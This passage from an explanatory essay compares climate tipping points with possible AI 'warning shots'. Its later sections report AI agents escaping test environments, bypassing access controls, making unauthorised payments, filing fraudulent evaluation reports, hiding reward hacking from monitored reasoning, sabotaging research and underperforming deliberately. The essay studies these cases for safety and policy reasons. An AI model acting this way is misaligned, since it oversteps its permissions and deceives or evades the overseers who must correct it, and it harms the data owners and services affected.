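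A single global threshold for corals is a simplification, because they differ in how much heat they tolerate and some may adapt. Ritchie (2025) stresses that crossing the threshold need not make the loss inevitable if the overshoot is short. But Global Tipping Points expects warming to pass 1.5°C within a few years and says that it must eventually fall towards 1°C to prevent the permanent loss of reefs. Even with rapid emissions cuts, that would take decades.

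Other critics object to the language of tipping points in general. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to prompt action, and that people confuse them with policy targets such as 1.5°C. In Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as "Tipping Points" May Backfire*, the climate scientist Robert Kopp points out that the effects of climate change are now plain to see. Visible disasters can change policy, as when New York City spent heavily on adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The coral case only partly supports this view, because mass bleaching is highly visible but has not led to sufficient emissions cuts.

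Governments have responded to general warnings about climate change. They adopted a 2°C limit in 2009 and added the aim of 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Global Tipping Points reports that the use of solar power and electric vehicles has accelerated rapidly since 2023. But it finds that current pledges and binding targets would probably still let warming exceed 2°C before 2100. Manjana Milkoreit of the University of Oslo told the University of Exeter that existing institutions do not yet account for the particular challenges of tipping points.

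Short-term warnings have prompted quicker but smaller responses. Satellites can show dangerous heat building up over a reef weeks before the worst bleaching. In 2023, restoration groups in Florida used that time to move corals from underwater nurseries into tanks on land. Global Tipping Points recommends reducing overfishing and nutrient pollution, which would make reefs more resilient. Local groups can take these steps without waiting for an international agreement, but the steps do not remove the heat.

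About 26 years passed between Hoegh-Guldberg's warning and the report that reefs were crossing their threshold, roughly the lead time that the Gulf Stream's jump gave in simulations. The response fell short even though the warning was early and largely correct. Under the cost-loss rule, one reason may be that each government would have paid for its own emissions cuts, while most of the benefit from protecting reefs would have gone to people in other countries. An AMOC collapse would directly threaten wealthy countries in northern Europe, which might respond more strongly, but they would still need other countries to cut emissions.

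## Whether AI will give warning shots before a catastrophe

The mass coral bleaching of 1998 was a visible, partial failure of reefs decades before they began crossing their tipping point. Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe hope for a similar warning, a smaller disaster that is early and alarming enough to make governments act.

In debates about AI, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event that falls short of catastrophe and could prompt people to act. It is unclear who first used the term this way. *Warning shot*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference work, includes an early example from March 2020, when Daniel Kokotajlo asked which warning-shot scenarios were most plausible. The explainer *What is a "warning shot"?* compares the idea to the COVID-19 pandemic, which exposed weaknesses in the world's defences against disease.

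A warning shot is itself something going wrong, whereas the early warning signals that researchers look for in the AMOC, such as slowing recovery, should show up in ordinary fluctuations before anything goes wrong.

### The argument that there is no fire alarm

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event would persuade people in time that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was close. He began with an experiment in which a room filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students were much less likely to respond when others in the room ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky explained this by saying that people fear looking foolish more than wasting effort.

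Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People still leave when it rings, because they know everyone else has heard it and nobody will be embarrassed to go.

There is no agreed signal that AGI is imminent. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, people once proposed that the signal would be AI beating humans at chess or Go, creating art or driving cars. AI has since done all of these without causing general alarm. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been another signal, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025 and people still disagreed about what it meant.

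Yudkowsky also claims that major technologies often seem decades away, even to experts, five years before they arrive. This is weaker support because his examples are all technologies that did arrive, so they cannot show how often people expected a breakthrough that never came. People have wrongly predicted human-level AI many times. The social argument does not depend on this history, and it implies that better evidence may not be enough unless people also agree beforehand on what would justify a response.

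### Whether smaller failures would come first

Early arguments about AI risk often assumed that everything would seem fine until it was too late. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption is weaker now because developers keep changing their models, the models' abilities are uneven, and progress may be gradual. An AI system with harmful aims might therefore attempt something it could not yet finish, and each new version would be another chance for this to happen in public.

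On the most hopeful version of this view, AI systems will fail on a large scale in ways that look malicious. They might embezzle money from their employers, threaten their users or desert in battle, and most people would then recognise the danger.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any earlier disaster would have to come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

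Whether AI gives usable warning shots before a catastrophe depends mainly on how long it can cause alarming harm but cannot escape human control. If that period lasts for years, there is time for several warning shots, but if it lasts only weeks, there may be none that anyone can act on.

A warning shot also has to change minds. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets three conditions: the event must surprise people, they must blame AI for it, and it must turn them against further AI development. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that people need to understand the risk beforehand, or they will not recognise the event as a warning.

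*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study suggesting that even a very large disaster might persuade few sceptics. If AI incidents killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage, sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%.

That change is larger than it seems, because it means the sceptics considered such a disaster about 2.5 times as likely if the greater danger was real as if it was not. The warning in the earlier example of 1,000 climate systems was not much stronger evidence, with a ratio of four, but the starting probability there was 10%. Under the cost-loss rule, even a 0.25% risk could justify expensive precautions if the possible loss were human extinction, but people who consider the risk that small may not reason this way.

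### OpenAI's 19 published cases

Several events in 2026 could count as warning shots. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the investigations that followed. Starting in mid-May, OpenAI agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had decided not to disclose this incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

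OpenAI then began publishing individual reports. By 16 October there were 19, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The incidents took place between January and 6 October, most of them in May or June, and OpenAI generally did not discover or disclose them until months later. They include:

- An agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website by bypassing the controls that had blocked its first request.
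- A model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September.
- An AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

In the first two cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was ethical or permitted. Anyone reading it at the time would have had a clear warning before the harm occurred.

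The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal shows how long a warning shot can take to reach a government. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
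| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. An AMOC signal is slow to confirm because the trend is hard to separate from natural variation. The Medicare breach was easy to recognise once someone looked, but OpenAI found it only in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the agency, through an address for public tip-offs.

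OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The delay would matter much more if the harm were still growing.

### What governments and companies did next

OpenAI, as quoted by Forlini, says it responded to these incidents by strengthening its security and blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It says it also extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company introduced a new process for staff to raise safety problems.

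Australia responded more forcefully. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He called the direct effects minor but the breach "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

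This is good evidence that an incident with little direct harm can prompt a government to act. The breach meets the first two conditions for an effective warning shot, since it surprised people and they blamed AI. It only partly meets the third, because the planned rules concern security, testing and disclosure, and the government did not propose to halt the development of more capable AI. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, also wanted Australia to use AI to find vulnerabilities before others did. That may be sensible, but it shows how an AI incident can become a reason to use more AI.

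The legislation is due in 2027, at least six months after the breach. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing transparency laws in the United States would not cover such incidents.

### Whether the incidents point to something worse

OpenAI and Anthropic offer a less alarming explanation for similar incidents they disclosed. They mostly blamed minor operational mistakes that gave models internet access, and tasks so difficult that the models cheated, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. If they are right, better security and more realistic tasks should prevent many such incidents.

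Forlini reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that automated graders probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training. When a grader fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model, which makes similar cheating more likely. The two explanations are compatible, because an impossible task gives a model the opportunity to cheat and a faulty grader reinforces the tendency. But Bengio's explanation is more worrying, because the tendency could persist in more capable models and on other tasks.

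The number of incidents does not settle whether AI will give warning shots before a catastrophe. A company found the 19 cases among billions of runs, when it had just started looking for them. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that found 698 incidents in AI transcripts posted on X, with a 4.9-fold rise in six months. Some of that rise could come from more people using AI agents and posting about them. A growing number of measurements can also create a false trend in climate records.

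The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a December report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). This is evidence against a steady progression towards catastrophe, provided that the tests can also detect well-hidden cheating.

### A signal that faded while its cause grew

A result from Google shows why this proviso matters. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning.

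Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

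Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and their number also rose by 26%. Silent hacks would then have increased from 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

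A warning signal can also fade for other reasons. Fortune reports that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra found that the model's written reasoning could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour than before.

### How far the comparison with climate holds

The absence of warning signs is even weaker evidence of safety for AI than for the climate, because AI models can adapt to the tests used to monitor them. Poor measurements can mask a loss of stability in the AMOC, but measuring the ocean does not change how it behaves. Developers train AI models on the results of their own tests, and training that penalises only visible misbehaviour also favours misbehaviour that is harder to see. This can happen without any intention to deceive, but intentional concealment is also possible. In tests, Anthropic has found models covertly sabotaging AI research that they objected to.

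Climate scientists also have an equation for how a stable state disappears, and well-tested physics for oceans and ice. AI researchers have nothing equivalent for catastrophe. Developers can often predict how a larger model's average error will fall, but not exactly which new abilities will appear.

Some apparent jumps in ability are predictable because they come from the way a test is scored. Suppose that a task has 20 steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong:

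| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An AI's ability to complete a task with many steps can seem to appear suddenly, even though its performance on each step improves gradually. Measuring the steps separately would give an earlier warning, but only for dangerous tasks that researchers had already identified and knew how to divide into steps.

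A self-sustaining change would be more like a climate tipping point. If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement leads to further ones. Suppose each is k times as large as the one before. When k is below 1, the total effect is 1/(1 − k) times the first improvement, or twice as large when k is 0.5 and ten times as large when k is 0.9. At k = 1 the process sustains itself. As with autocorrelation, most of the rise comes close to this threshold. Nobody can yet measure k reliably. Google's report found that AI was automating parts of AI research, but it found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole.

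Another difference is that the forcing on the AMOC builds up over decades, whereas AI companies release new models months apart. By mid-October, a few weeks after discovering the unauthorised cryptocurrency payment, OpenAI already had a newer flagship model than the one responsible. If a warning takes months to confirm, a more dangerous system may already exist by then.

AI is the easier case in two respects. There is only one AMOC, but researchers can run an AI model thousands of times, change one condition and count both missed warnings and false alarms. These tests are informative about particular kinds of misbehaviour, but not about catastrophe itself, which nobody has observed. The action delay in the time budget could also be very short, because developers can stop a training run at once, while the warming effect of past emissions persists for centuries. The delay would be much longer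 if a model had already copied itself beyond its developer's control, and one company's decision to stop would not bind its competitors.

### Deciding before the warning

If people hesitate because nobody has agreed on what counts as an alarm, they could agree in advance. Several AI companies have published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they will require if a model reaches them. Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses the model against levels for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

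These thresholds resemble the trigger that a plan to hold SAI in reserve would need. They can shorten the decision delay without requiring a disaster first, and they make a vague worry testable. A capability threshold can also give earlier notice than a warning shot, because a model may be able to do something dangerous long before it does so.

A threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model crosses it. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, some specialists thought OpenAI might already have passed its own limits. A model could also score below its real ability because testers failed to bring out its full performance or because it underperformed deliberately. Google's report considers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

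The companies also face a conflict of interest, because they write the thresholds, run many of the tests and lose money if they delay a release. Australia's plan for independent assessments would address part of this problem. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes that governments agree beforehand which events would require action, so that they don't have to start negotiating after a disaster.

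As in the fishery model, people can take more risk when a test gives no warning. A developer that would have been cautious with an untested AI model may release it widely once it scores below the threshold for dangerous abilities, so a test that misses those abilities could be worse than no test.
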